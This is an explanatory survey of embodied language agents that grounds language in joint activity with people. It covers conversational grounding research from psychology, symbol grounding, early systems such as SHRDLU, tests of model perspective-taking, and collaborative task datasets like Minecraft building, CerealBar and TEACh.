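# Embodied language agents that work and talk with people: grounding language in joint activity

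## What joint activity, common ground and grounding mean

An embodied language agent is a computer program that perceives and acts through a body while using language with people. The body can be a robot with cameras and arms, or a character in a simulated world such as a video game. People who build these agents take their methods from robotics and machine learning, but much of their vocabulary comes from psychologists who, from the 1960s on, recorded pairs of people talking as they did a practical task together.

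Suppose Ana is making lentil soup with a robot, and there are two bowls on the counter, one blue and one white. While stirring the pot with her back half turned, she says, "Put the onions in the bowl." Which bowl she means depends on what she can see from the stove and which one she and the robot have been using. The robot responds by moving, and Ana may not be watching. If she says "no, the other one" when its arm is halfway there, the robot has to change course. If she had instead asked a chatbot how long red lentils take to cook, her question would have contained nearly everything needed to answer it, and one reply would have been enough.

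Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, place uses of AI on a spectrum between these two cases. At one end, the user specifies a task and gets a single response. There is little ambiguity, and if the response misses, the person does most of the repair. At the other end, the person and the machine have to agree on the goal, revise it as they go and catch each other's mistakes. The paper also lists habits of language models that work poorly there, such as long one-off replies that leave the person to do the work of alignment.

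### Joint activity and common ground

Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford University, based his account of language on joint activities, such as shaking hands or dancing a waltz, which people can only do together by coordinating their actions. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use the example of two pianists, Alan and Barbara, playing a Mozart duet. The pianists must coordinate content by playing the same piece, and process by matching their entrances, tempo and loudness. Conversation requires both kinds of coordination. When Alan says "my dogs" to mean his feet, Barbara has to understand it that way. He also has to speak when she is listening, and she has to show him that she is.

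Joint activity depends on common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and take each other to share. Ana may know that the salt has run out, and the robot may have detected the empty jar with its camera, but the fact is not common ground until each can count on the other knowing it. Then Ana can say "soy sauce, then" and expect the robot to understand that she wants to use that instead of salt.

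Clark and Brennan call the process that adds to common ground "grounding". "Conversational grounding" is clearer, because AI researchers also use "grounding" for something else. Clark and Brennan's model has two phases. In the presentation phase, A produces an utterance for B to consider, assuming that if B gives strong enough evidence, he can believe she has understood it. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence that she believes she understands, assuming that once A notices it, he will also believe she understands. A contribution to the conversation requires both phases.

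Their example comes from a corpus of recorded English conversation. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling a little before the last word. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". Alan uttered a question in his first turn, but on this account he had not asked it until Barbara had checked what he said, he had answered her, and she was ready to reply. The model is better at describing finished conversations than at guiding a program in the middle of one, so the computer scientist David Traum later broke its phases into smaller "grounding acts".

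Understanding is never perfect, so partners move on when both believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. This is called the grounding criterion. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, describe a man telling someone where he lives. A listener who has to find the house will insist on the details, but one who is making conversation at a party will not. In the kitchen, "Ben is allergic to celery" needs much more checking than "a bit more pepper". When the criterion is strict, people use special techniques. For example, callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back, digit for digit, more than 70% of the time.

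A lack of complaint is weak evidence of understanding, and Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence. The most common forms are acknowledgements ("uh huh" or a nod), a relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question, and continued attention. If every acknowledgement needed its own acknowledgement, no exchange would end. A relevant next turn avoids this problem because it shows understanding and also moves the conversation forward. An action can do the same. When the robot picks up the blue bowl, Ana can see which bowl it has chosen.

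Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, divide the listener's part into four levels. The listener must attend to the voice, identify the words, understand what the speaker means by them, and consider doing what the speaker proposes. Evidence of success at one level is also evidence of success at the levels below it, so a fitting answer also shows that the listener heard. The levels help diagnose a machine's failures. A robot that stands still after "put the onions in the bowl" may have missed the sound, misheard a word, failed to settle on a bowl, or found the bowl out of reach. Ana's best response differs in each case.

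### Least collaborative effort

In older theories, a speaker looks for the shortest expression that will let the listener identify the thing. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call this a literary model, since it treats a speaker like a writer addressing distant readers. They replace it with the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that partners try to minimise the work they both do from the start of a contribution until both accept it. Unlike the older theories, this principle predicts that a speaker will sometimes offer a description he knows to be poor, because he is short of time or cannot tell what his partner will recognise, and because fixing it together takes less effort than perfecting it alone. He may end it on a rising tone to invite his partner to accept or reject it before he goes on.

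The kinds of effort that communication takes depend on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties of media, and face-to-face talk has six of them, including shared surroundings and the ability to send and receive at once. Typed conversation between two terminals has three: messages arrive roughly as they are produced, turns stay in order, and the text stays on the screen to reread. So an agent that moves from a chat window into a kitchen gains a shared view but loses the written record. Delays that would hardly matter in email also become a problem, because people talking face to face read meaning into even a short pause.

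### Naming shapes that have no names

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied how partners settle on a description by seating two students at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same twelve cards, showing black figures from the Chinese tangram puzzle, which look vaguely like people or animals and have no standard names. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, had to put the second set in the same order, and the two could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then reshuffled both sets and the pair repeated the task, for six trials in all. Eight pairs took part, each for about 25 minutes.

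Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one, and the overall error rate was only 2%. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater". Researchers have since tried to reproduce this shortening in computer models of reference.

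The matchers helped word the descriptions, which is better evidence that the partners worked together than shorter descriptions alone. Matchers asked for more detail on 36% of placements in the first trial and 3% in the last. Sometimes they rejected the director's description and offered their own. One director struggled to describe a figure, mentioning a person carrying something and an upside-down hat. The matcher suggested a guy pointing to the left, and the director used her description on the next trial.

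Descriptions also shrank within a trial as the array filled. In the first trial they shrank by 4.6 words with each position filled, as expected when fewer candidate cards remain, but by the sixth trial they shrank by only 0.4 words. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs reason that the slope should have stayed the same if directors were giving only as much information as they needed to distinguish a card from those remaining. Part of the flattening arises because descriptions that average 8 words have little room to shrink. But even as a share of average length, the decline per position roughly halved, from about 11% to 5%, which fits the idea that pairs had come to rely on settled names.

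Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs say that their experiment did not test the grounding criterion. Boaz Keysar raised a broader problem in *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997). Many experiments on common ground would come out the same way if people used whatever information they had, without considering whether their partner had it too. He argued that to show an effect of common ground, an experimenter must hold the information constant and vary only whether it is common ground. The tangram task does not do this, and a director who only remembered his own last description would also shorten it.

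Memory alone doesn't fully explain why people shorten their descriptions, because Krauss and Weinheimer found in the 1960s that people shorten them less when talking into a tape recorder. That finding shows that feedback matters, but not that speakers keep track of what is mutually known. The difference matters for anyone building an agent. A robot that relies on a record of the conversation may manage a long stretch of cooking, but go wrong when Ana leaves the room and something changes while she is out.

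### Building with and without a shared view

Clark and Krych moved to a building task and varied whether one partner could watch the other work. A director told a builder how to assemble ten Lego models of six to eight blocks each, from a prototype that only the director could see. For 14 pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's hands and blocks from the director. Another 14 pairs worked without it. On half the trials, a second, higher barrier kept the partners from seeing each other's faces. Ten more pairs did not interact. The director recorded instructions, and the builder later worked from the tape, stopping and rewinding at will.

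| | Blocks in view | Blocks behind a barrier | Taped instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build a model | 90 s | 194 s | 245 s (builder only) |
| Words spoken per model, both partners | 213 | 450 | no conversation |
| Models with an error | 4% | 5% | 39% |

When a barrier hid the blocks, pairs took twice as long and talked twice as much, but the extra talk kept their accuracy almost the same. On one model that Clark and Krych timed closely, checking that a block was in the right place took 21% of the time with the barrier and 5% without it.

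Builders did far worse when they had only taped instructions and no live partner. The best taped pair did only as well as the worst live pair that worked with the barrier. The builder who used the worst tape got all ten models wrong, and a second builder given the same tape got nine wrong, so the fault lay largely in the instructions. The directors could study each prototype for as long as they wanted, but they still could not foresee what a builder would need to hear.

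Seeing each other's faces made no significant difference on any measure. The task involved objects on a table, so the result may not apply to activities such as comforting someone. Even in this task, builders glanced up when a director hesitated, and one director waited until her partner was looking before she shook her head.

The videotapes show where the saved time came from. In 16 clips of pairs with the blocks in view, builders made 332 distinct hand moves. In about 60% of these, they either held up a block for inspection or "poised" it, Clark and Krych's term for holding it just above the spot where they thought it should go. Finger-pointing occurred five times. A poise works as a question, and builders usually began the first one for a block before the director had finished describing the place, by about 0.6 seconds on average. Directors generally answered within a second, and at least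 44 times they interrupted themselves to do it. One was saying "on the right hand half of the" when she saw the block over the correct spot. She said "yes" and then finished her sentence. Builders behind the barrier made no such displays. This is awkward for robot designers because much of the grounding happened without words from the builder and in the middle of the director's sentences.

### Grounding words in things

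The Lego builders all knew beforehand what "blue" and "on top of" mean, but we cannot assume that a machine does. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning for the system itself, when the program handles them purely by their shape and their meaning is in the heads of the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to other entries and never to the things the words refer to. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts, but Harnad thought it impossible to learn a first language this way.

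A common reply was to connect the symbols to cameras and other sensors. Harnad thought this hid the difficulty, because picking out the things a word covers from raw sensory input is nearly the whole problem of cognition. He proposed building up from the senses, starting with iconic representations, which are analogue copies of what reaches the sense organs. These are enough to judge whether two horses look alike, but not to identify both as horses, because the possible images blend into one another with no clear boundary between horses and mules. Identifying horses requires categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from anything easily confused with them.

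Harnad expected people to learn most of these features from experience, and he suggested neural networks as a mechanism. Once people have names for some categories, they can learn other words from descriptions. For example, anyone with grounded words for "bowl" and "hole" can learn that a colander is a bowl with holes. Vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, now learn links between words and pictures from huge collections of captioned images. Researchers still disagree about whether this gives the models' words meaning in Harnad's sense.

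Symbol grounding connects words to things, and conversational grounding is how partners establish that they understand each other. Ana's robot needs both. Without conversational grounding, it could label every object on the counter and still put the onions in the wrong bowl because it never checked which one she meant. It could also ask "the blue one?" at the right moment and then reach for a saucepan lid if it lacked symbol grounding. Poelitz and colleagues add that a language model can appear to do conversational grounding merely by repeating its partner's wording, with no shared plan. Their benchmark therefore tests for common ground by whether the person and machine coordinate their actions on a puzzle.

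### Two early machines

Programs that combined talk with action are older than most of this theory. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1968–70. According to the web page *SHRDLU*, the user sat at a teletype and a display screen showed a small world of blocks. Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language* explains that the program answered questions, carried out commands and accepted new information, and that it used the earlier conversation and its knowledge of the blocks world to interpret ambiguous sentences. In the annotated dialogue in *Winograd's SHRDLU*, the user tells the program to grasp the pyramid when the scene holds three, and it does nothing and replies that it does not understand which one the user means. Later in the dialogue, context settles the same phrase. But a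 computer simulated both the arm and the table, as the course page *SHRDLU the Robot* notes. Every block was already a symbol with a known position, so Harnad's problem never came up. Because the user typed, the program did not have to handle speech or most of the timing of spoken conversation. The user could move the blocks only by giving orders, so the program never had to cope with a partner reaching for the same block.

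Ten years later, also at MIT, Bolt's *Put-That-There* (1980) let a person move simple shapes around a large screen by speaking and pointing together. Pointing let the user say "that" instead of giving a whole description, and speech made pointing more precise. According to an online entry titled *Put That There*, a wrist sensor tracked the gestures and a head-mounted microphone picked up the voice, so the machine did not have to find the person in an image. Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen, in *Put-that-there*, describe a system that also asked the user aloud about ambiguous input, because they assumed that speech recognition would never be fully accurate. The shapes, though, were entries in the computer's own database, and the machine's only part in the task was to carry out commands, so it did not need to estimate what the user knew or would do next.

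## Why talking and acting with people is hard for machines

Ana asks a robot for a mug, and it passes her a white one. Two blue mugs, A and B, are also on the counter. Ana and the robot can both see mug A, but mug B is behind a box, where only the robot can see it. Holding the white mug, Ana says, "Pass me the other one."

Most people would hand her mug A. To do the same reliably, a robot has to handle several difficulties at once, most of which a chatbot that answers typed questions does not face.

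### Five words and two blue mugs

None of Ana's five words describes a mug. "One" stands in for a noun she left out, and "other" means other than the white mug, which she doesn't mention either. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) lists seven kinds of clue that speakers use to pick out an object: its category, its physical properties, pointing, its spatial relation to other things, its position ("the top one"), its use ("the knife drawer") and earlier mentions in the conversation. Ana relies almost entirely on what has just happened, so a robot could label every object on the counter correctly and still pick up the wrong mug.

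People also use different details to identify the same object. ALFRED, a 2020 collection of simulated household tasks, includes descriptions by people who watched videos of the tasks. For one video, Lindes and Skiker found that one person wrote "yellow handled knife", another wrote "the knife", and a third described it as being between the lettuce and the apple.

Both blue mugs are "other" than the white one, but Ana can see only mug A. People sometimes fail to allow for such differences in what each person can see. In an experiment that Keysar and colleagues published in 2000, a participant followed instructions from a "director" sitting opposite to move objects around a grid of slots. Some slots had backs that hid their contents from the director. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) recounts one episode in which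 the director asked for the tape, meaning a cassette that both could see. The participant reached for a roll of sticky tape instead, even though the back of its slot made it obvious that the director could not see it.

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, showed models pictures in which a partition hid the largest block from a "director" across the table. The director said "move the largest block", and the model had to name the block it would move. Five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. When the prompt first asked which blocks the director could see, that share rose by 12 to 88 percentage points across the six models, although they mostly listed the visible blocks correctly. The question probably led the models to interpret "the largest block" as the largest in their own view. When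 the prompt stated what the director knew and referred to, fewer than 1% of replies listed the visible blocks correctly but still chose the hidden one.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model in the test, was tested only with the extra question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies. So the strongest models may have little trouble with a still picture of Ana's counter. But a designer who gives a cheaper model a sensible-looking extra step, such as "first list what Ana can see", could make the robot worse. An added step can also help. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier test by Zhang and colleagues in which asking a question first raised the average share of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%.

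The robot also can't simply ignore objects Ana cannot see. If she put mug B behind the box herself, she may well mean that one.

If she had said "the one on the left", the robot would also have had to decide whose left she meant. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, asked models which symbol a person in a picture would see on a given side. OpenAI's o3 was right 77% of the time when the person's viewpoint was close to its own and 31% when it was nearly opposite. They tested none of the newer models that Guo and colleagues used.

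Ana hasn't said what the mug is for. Either blue mug will do for serving tea to a guest, but if she wants the one with her measured stock in it, only one is right. Requests for longer tasks leave out more. Lindes and Skiker point out that "cook the potato in the microwave" leaves the robot to find the potato and put it in, "cook an egg" doesn't specify whether to boil or scramble it, and "cook dinner" leaves out nearly everything.

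A wrong guess also does more harm in a kitchen than in a chat window, where Ana can ignore a bad answer and ask again. If mug B holds her stock and the robot empties it to give her a clean mug, the stock is gone. The robot could ask before it acts, but that would interrupt her.

### A partner who does not wait

*What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (Schlangen, 2023) starts by defining face-to-face interaction as a "direct, purposeful encounter of free and independent, but similar agents". Because the agents are free, neither can force the other to understand. Because they are independent, time passes for both, and one can act while the other is still thinking. Because they are similar, they can assume they share a good deal of knowledge, but they find out how much they share only by interacting.

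From this Schlangen works out five kinds of knowledge that the agent needs. Each does some work in the mug scene.

| Kind of knowledge | What it contributes to "pass me the other one" |
|---|---|
| The language, including the intentions people express with it | "Pass me" here asks for a handover and not for someone to overtake her |
| The world | Mugs may hold liquid, and some are hot |
| The situation | There are two blue mugs, a box and a busy stove |
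| The discourse so far | "Other" contrasts with the white mug |
| The other agent's beliefs, desires and intentions | Ana probably doesn't know that mug B is there |

He adds four processes that connect this knowledge to the current situation. The agent must process events as they happen, learn during the interaction, establish understanding with its partner (conversational grounding), and combine words with gestures, faces and the objects around it.

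A robot working with a person has to process events as they unfold, because the person keeps acting while it computes. While the robot works out which mug Ana means, she may reach for mug A herself, and then the robot's correct answer is out of date and its arm is in her way. Software that waits for the end of a sentence before it starts to compute is poorly suited to a partner who moves. The Lego directors in Clark and Krych's experiment broke off mid-sentence to confirm what a builder was doing, which a robot that takes strict turns could not do.

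Ana also adapts to the robot. After it has brought the wrong thing twice, she may start slowly saying "the blue mug next to the kettle". The robot then succeeds more often because she is doing more of the work. Her recorded speech reflects this robot's weaknesses, so engineers who train a better robot on those recordings will prepare it for someone who has learned to expect little from a robot.

Schlangen uses his list to show how little popular research tasks demand. In Visual Dialog, one party asks written questions about an image and the other answers. The roles are fixed and the two strictly take turns, so the answering program doesn't need to model its partner or check that they understand each other. Following directions through a simulated building requires a richer model of the situation but even less conversation. He suspects that researchers chose these tasks because they suited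 the available methods. His paper is an analysis, not an experiment, so it can show that a task leaves something out but not how much the omission matters in practice.

Even with all of this in place, engineers have no formula for whether the robot has helped Ana, whereas a chess program can check whether it has won. The robot might bring her the right mug too late, or reach across her face to deliver it.

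There is also little data to learn from. By 2014, researchers were training word representations on 840 billion tokens of web text. ALFRED has a little over 8,000 demonstrations and about 25,000 written descriptions. The people who wrote the descriptions each watched a video alone and never spoke to the agent. Even recordings of people and robots together would show only how each person responded to what the robot did, not how they would have responded if it had done something else.

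### How much can a machine learn from text?

Text is much more plentiful than recordings of people working together, but Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that a machine cannot learn enough from text alone. They sorted the data available to a learner into five "world scopes": small curated collections of text, the text of the internet, perception, embodiment (acting and seeing what happens) and the social world. They placed most language research of the time at the internet level.

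They also proposed tests for the higher levels. A learner does not belong at the perception level if it can succeed at its task without perceiving anything. It does not belong at the embodiment level if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences. This test would probably rule out SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks. A learner reaches the social level only if its goals require cooperation with a person, as the goals of Ana's robot do.

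The argument for giving agents perception and action is that writers leave out the obvious, because they assume readers have seen and handled the same things. Bisk and colleagues expected that even an agent that had watched endless hours of video would fail to answer "Would a ceramic or paper plate make a better frisbee?", because it had never thrown anything. They also saw diminishing returns from ever larger text models.

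Neither expectation has held up well. Language models now answer the frisbee question easily, probably because enough people have thrown plates and written about it, and larger models trained on more text kept improving. The argument about the social world has held up better. A learner that has only a fixed body of text never finds out how its own words affect people. Bisk and colleagues give the example of "Don't be a fool!", which one listener takes as playful and another, who had a bad time at school, finds hurtful. The robot can't work out from general knowledge of English how Ana would take it.

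*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes a stricter argument, starting from a definition of meaning. Let *E* be the set of expressions in a language and *I* the set of communicative intents, the things speakers try to get across. Meaning is a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I* containing the pairs (*e*, *i*) in which someone can use *e* to convey *i*, and understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. The paper separates this from conventional meaning, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, which pairs an expression with the standing meaning *s* that it keeps in every use. "Pass me the other one" always has the same *s*, but its *i* depends on the situation, and here it is that the robot should bring blue mug A. The listener gets from *s* to *i* by using knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's mind.

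Bender and Koller argue that a program trained only on expressions has nothing from which to learn either relation. They imagine two people on separate islands who chat by telegraph. A very clever octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can only reply, "Cool idea, great job!" When she asks how to fight off a bear, it has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

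*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objected that an octopus lonely enough to join a conversation must already have some concept of communication, and held that text could in principle be enough to learn meaning. Current models weakened the octopus story more than this objection did, because they give sensible advice on bears and catapults. But Bender and Koller's central claim is about learners that get only linguistic form. They allow that a learner could pick up some meaning if it had more than that, such as photos paired with text or the tests in public computer code, which match inputs to outputs. Today's leading models also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, so their successes can't show what text alone would have taught them.

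Studies of models that learned from text alone give mixed results. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) reviews several. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 the numerical screen codes for some colour names, and it then gave good codes for colours they had not shown it. Li and colleagues compared 12 text-only language models with 14 image-only models and found that a linear mapping could line up the language models' internal representations with those of the image models.

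That result bears on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a model learns from English text and photos, with nothing linking the two, and then has to point out the cute thing in a picture. They call the test ridiculous. The mapping suggests that the link may be fairly easy to learn, although that still takes some matched examples.

Other comparisons between models and people show what text leaves out. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models came close to people on emotion but had poor knowledge of how things feel and how bodies handle them. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two experiments on how people describe the properties of concepts and repeated them on 21 language models, including leading ones. It found a large and consistent gap between models and people for abstract concepts.

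The case for experience also draws on how children learn. Bender and Koller cite a study in which English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from television or radio. *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions* (Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) describes a Flemish toddler who heard adults say "goed weekend" when they parted at day care and began saying it whenever he or she left the room for a few minutes. The child had worked out from the situation that the phrase was a farewell, but not that it referred to Saturday and Sunday. Beuls and Van Eecke argue that language models need so much data, and have a weak grasp of what speakers imply, because they lack such situations. This evidence shows how children learn language, but it doesn't rule out other ways of learning it, especially for a machine that reads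 far more words than any child hears.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, drawing on the philosophy of mind, distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Words can connect to things in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to a partner's understanding (Clark and Brennan's sense), or to a store of facts. They argue that only the first, "referential grounding", solves Harnad's problem, because the others connect representations to other representations. By this reasoning, Harnad's own proposal to ground words in the senses does not solve it either.

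The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for reference. A system's internal states must carry information about the thing through some chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying it. The paper argues that language models can meet the causal condition through the people who wrote the text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet our word for it refers to it because we learned the word from others. The paper's main example of selection is the training stage in which human raters reward truthful answers. Success then depends on how the world is, so the model can be wrong about the world and not just about the next word. On this view a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and connecting a language model to a robot that carries out its commands adds nothing to what its words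 refer to.

In a blog post on the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière treat vision-language-action models as a more interesting case because their training ties seeing and moving to success in a task.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that the model's connection to the world comes from the human raters, and that no test in language could distinguish real grounding from very good command of language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from referential grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they make no claim about understanding, which keeps their conclusion defensible but limits its use to a robot designer.

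Even if they are right that a model trained on text has internal states that refer to mugs, training cannot settle which mug "the other one" refers to. That depends on what Ana is holding and what she has seen, so the robot has to find out in the kitchen, with working perception and some estimate of what she knows. Bender and Koller's distinction between *s* and *i* explains why. But neither they nor Bisk and colleagues have shown that a machine must learn its language through a body before it can use a camera in this way.

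## Choosing a joint task and recording people doing it

Engineers who want to build a robot for Ana's kitchen must first choose a shared task for it to learn, then record people doing that task. Making soup would be an awkward first choice because a program can't easily tell whether the soup came out right, and a burnt pan can't be reset for the next pair of people. Many researchers have therefore used video games or simulated chores, in which a computer logs every move and checks the result. The choice of task also affects what the agent learns. For example, it won't learn to ask questions from a task in which nobody needs to ask any.

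### What each choice brings in

**Roles.** If one partner knows the goal and only the other can act, the task is mostly giving and following instructions, which makes it easy to score. Partners with equal roles must also work out who does what. For *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded 18 pairs of strangers playing Portal 2, a puzzle game in which players open linked doorways in walls and floors. The players sat in separate rooms, talked over a voice call and had no assigned leader. Equal roles allow negotiation but don't guarantee it. Most pairs shared the talking fairly evenly, but in one session one player spoke for almost 21 minutes and the other for three and a half.

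**Views.** Partners who see different things have more reason to talk, but they also have to work out whose left and right they mean. For example, two Portal players stood face to face while one guided the other out of a box. When the guide said to go right, the trapped player asked whose right and stepped sideways to show what they had understood. The players seemed to have settled the question, but when the guide said "left", the trapped player switched to the guide's point of view and went the wrong way.

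Typed chat gives researchers a clean transcript, but it hides hesitations and much of how people correct themselves. An automatic labeller marked 1,922 of the roughly 24,500 spoken Portal utterances as corrections and 532 as requests for clarification. These counts are rough, because the automatic labeller agreed with human labellers less often than the human labellers agreed with one another.

Turn-based play makes it clear which action carries out which instruction. This is less clear in real time, when people both talk and fall silent as they work. The median gap between speakers was 666 milliseconds in Portal, compared with 380 in a corpus of ordinary conversation.

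**Simulated or physical.** A simulator can restore the same starting scene many times, but it limits what people can do. Portal characters can't point, for example, so players fired their portal guns at the spot they meant. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists five difficulties of physical work: the agent sees only part of the scene, cannot fully simulate what will happen, cannot always undo an action, must keep pace with the world, and cannot always check the outcome. Several of these arose in *SigmaCollab* (Bohus, Andrist and colleagues, 2025), which recorded people doing jobs such as fitting skateboard wheels with help from an AI assistant in a headset. Some participants made mistakes they could not undo, such as crushing a badge in a press, and the cameras could not show whether a screw was tight.

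If the task has a fixed goal, a program can decide when the pair has finished. If people choose their own goals, they also talk about what to do next, which takes up much of real cooking, but then someone has to judge the result. DeepMind's Playhouse, a simulated playroom, falls between the two because players improvise tasks for each other from short prompts.

### Building in Minecraft

*Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft* (Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier, 2019) uses a task much like the version of Clark and Krych's Lego task in which the blocks were in view. An Architect sees a target structure and types instructions to a Builder, who has 120 blocks in six colours. The Architect can move around and watch the Builder work, but cannot place blocks and is invisible to the Builder. Both can type at any time.

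Forty students played 509 games over three weeks, building 150 different structures. An average game lasted about eight and a half minutes, during which the pair exchanged about 31 messages and the Builder placed or removed a block about 50 times. Architects wrote most of the text. Their messages averaged 7.9 words or punctuation marks, compared with 2.9 for Builders.

The computer can measure how much work remains. Let *T* be the set of blocks in the target and *S* the set built so far, each block defined by its colour and position. Because a copy counts wherever it stands and whichever way it faces, the program tries alignments *A* that shift and turn the target. For each one, it computes

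diff(*T*, *S*, *A*) = (*A*(*T*) − *S*) ∪ (*S* − *A*(*T*)),

which contains the blocks still to place and the blocks to remove. If the target is a row of three red blocks and the Builder has made a row of red, red, blue, the smallest difference has two members, a red block to add and a blue one to take away. The pair has finished when some alignment leaves nothing.

Much of the language makes sense only to someone watching. Architects wrote "two more in the same direction" or "one right from the last thing you built". They also named shapes, much as the tangram directors did, with phrases such as "a heart that looks diseased" and "r-windows", a term one Architect coined and kept using. Builders asked questions, reported running out of red blocks, and sometimes went ahead without an instruction because they thought they knew what the Architect wanted.

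The game leaves out weight, hands and voices. More than half the targets include blocks that float in the air. The Builder can't see the Architect, so the Architect can't communicate by pointing, nodding or looking at a block. The Architect also can't reach over and fix a mistake, as Ana would.

### Collecting cards in CerealBar

Suhr, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions*, let both partners act. In their game, CerealBar, a leader and a follower take turns walking around a simulated landscape and selecting cards by stepping on them. They earn a point for each set of three cards that all differ in colour, shape and number of symbols. The leader sees the whole map but gets fewer steps per turn than the follower, who sees only what is in front of them, so a leader who ignores the follower scores badly.

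Suhr and colleagues collected 1,202 games between pairs of people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Leaders planned ahead and divided the work. One leader told the follower to "head toward the yellow hearts, but don't pick them up yet" and went to fetch another card first.

The follower cannot reply. They carry out an instruction, mark it as finished and only then see the next one. This lets researchers match words to moves exactly, but a confused follower can only guess, and the leader has to notice any mistake on the map. Most of the conversational grounding that Clark and Brennan described therefore cannot happen.

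### Household chores in TEACh

*TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) is closer to Ana's kitchen. Its tasks are set in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, and range from watering a plant to preparing breakfast. A Commander knows the task, can search for objects and sees a map, but appears only as a floating camera. A Follower moves around and handles objects but can't see the task list. The two type to each other without fixed turns.

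Paid workers played 4,365 sessions for a total of $105,000, about $24 each. The released set keeps 3,047 sessions, all successful, so a model trained on it has no examples of pairs giving up. Watering a plant took about 6 messages on average, and making breakfast took about 28.

The recording instructions told the Follower to open with "What should I do today?" and the Commander not to list all the steps at once, so some of the back-and-forth comes from these rules rather than from the task. Some messages are also about the software. *Dialog Acts for Task-Driven Embodied Agents* (2022) sorted the messages into 18 types, including one for comments about the recording interface.

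| | Minecraft building | CerealBar | TEACh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs | Architect | Leader | Commander |
| Who can act | Builder | Both | Follower |
| Who can type | Both | Leader | Both |
| Timing | Free | Turns | Free |
| Recorded games | 509 | 1,202 | 3,047 |

### What researchers use now

Researchers still work with the Minecraft corpus. *MDC-R* (2025) adds labels for what each expression refers to, and *BAP v2* (2025) uses the games to test whether a model can predict the Builder's next moves. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU* (2021) also used the Architect and Builder roles, while MindCraft used Minecraft to study what partners believe about each other. *CB2* (2023) rebuilt CerealBar with options for richer language and closer collaboration. PARTNR is a newer simulated benchmark in which a person and a robot share household chores.

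Several recordings from 2025 and 2026 again capture speech, gaze and gesture. They include the Portal and SigmaCollab recordings and *Look and Tell* (Deichler, 2025), which has 3.67 hours of speech, eye tracking and video from two viewpoints, with labels on 2,707 referring expressions. *Listening with the Eyes* (2026) labels the timing of pointing gestures to the millisecond, because people at a counter say "this one", while most benchmarks use instructions that name the object fully.

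The Portal, SigmaCollab and Look and Tell recordings total less than 30 hours, so they suit testing better than training a large model from scratch. Most benchmarks focus on whether the agent acts correctly. Chen and colleagues examined 64 benchmarks and found only five that explicitly test whether an agent can predict the effects of its actions, and three that test whether it can check the result.

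### A hidden person in the machine

TEACh asked one worker in each pair to pretend to be a robot and reminded the other that "the robot" was a person who deserved respect. Its recordings show how people imagine talking to a household robot, which may not be how they would talk to a real one.

Wizard-of-Oz recording lets designers hear what people say to a machine before anyone has built it. A hidden person operates the machine while the participant believes it is working by itself. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), researchers staged encounters in which a street robot got stuck and needed help from passers-by. One researcher drove the robot and moved its flag. Another listened over a video call and chose preset phrases to show on its screen, such as "Sorry, I don't understand".

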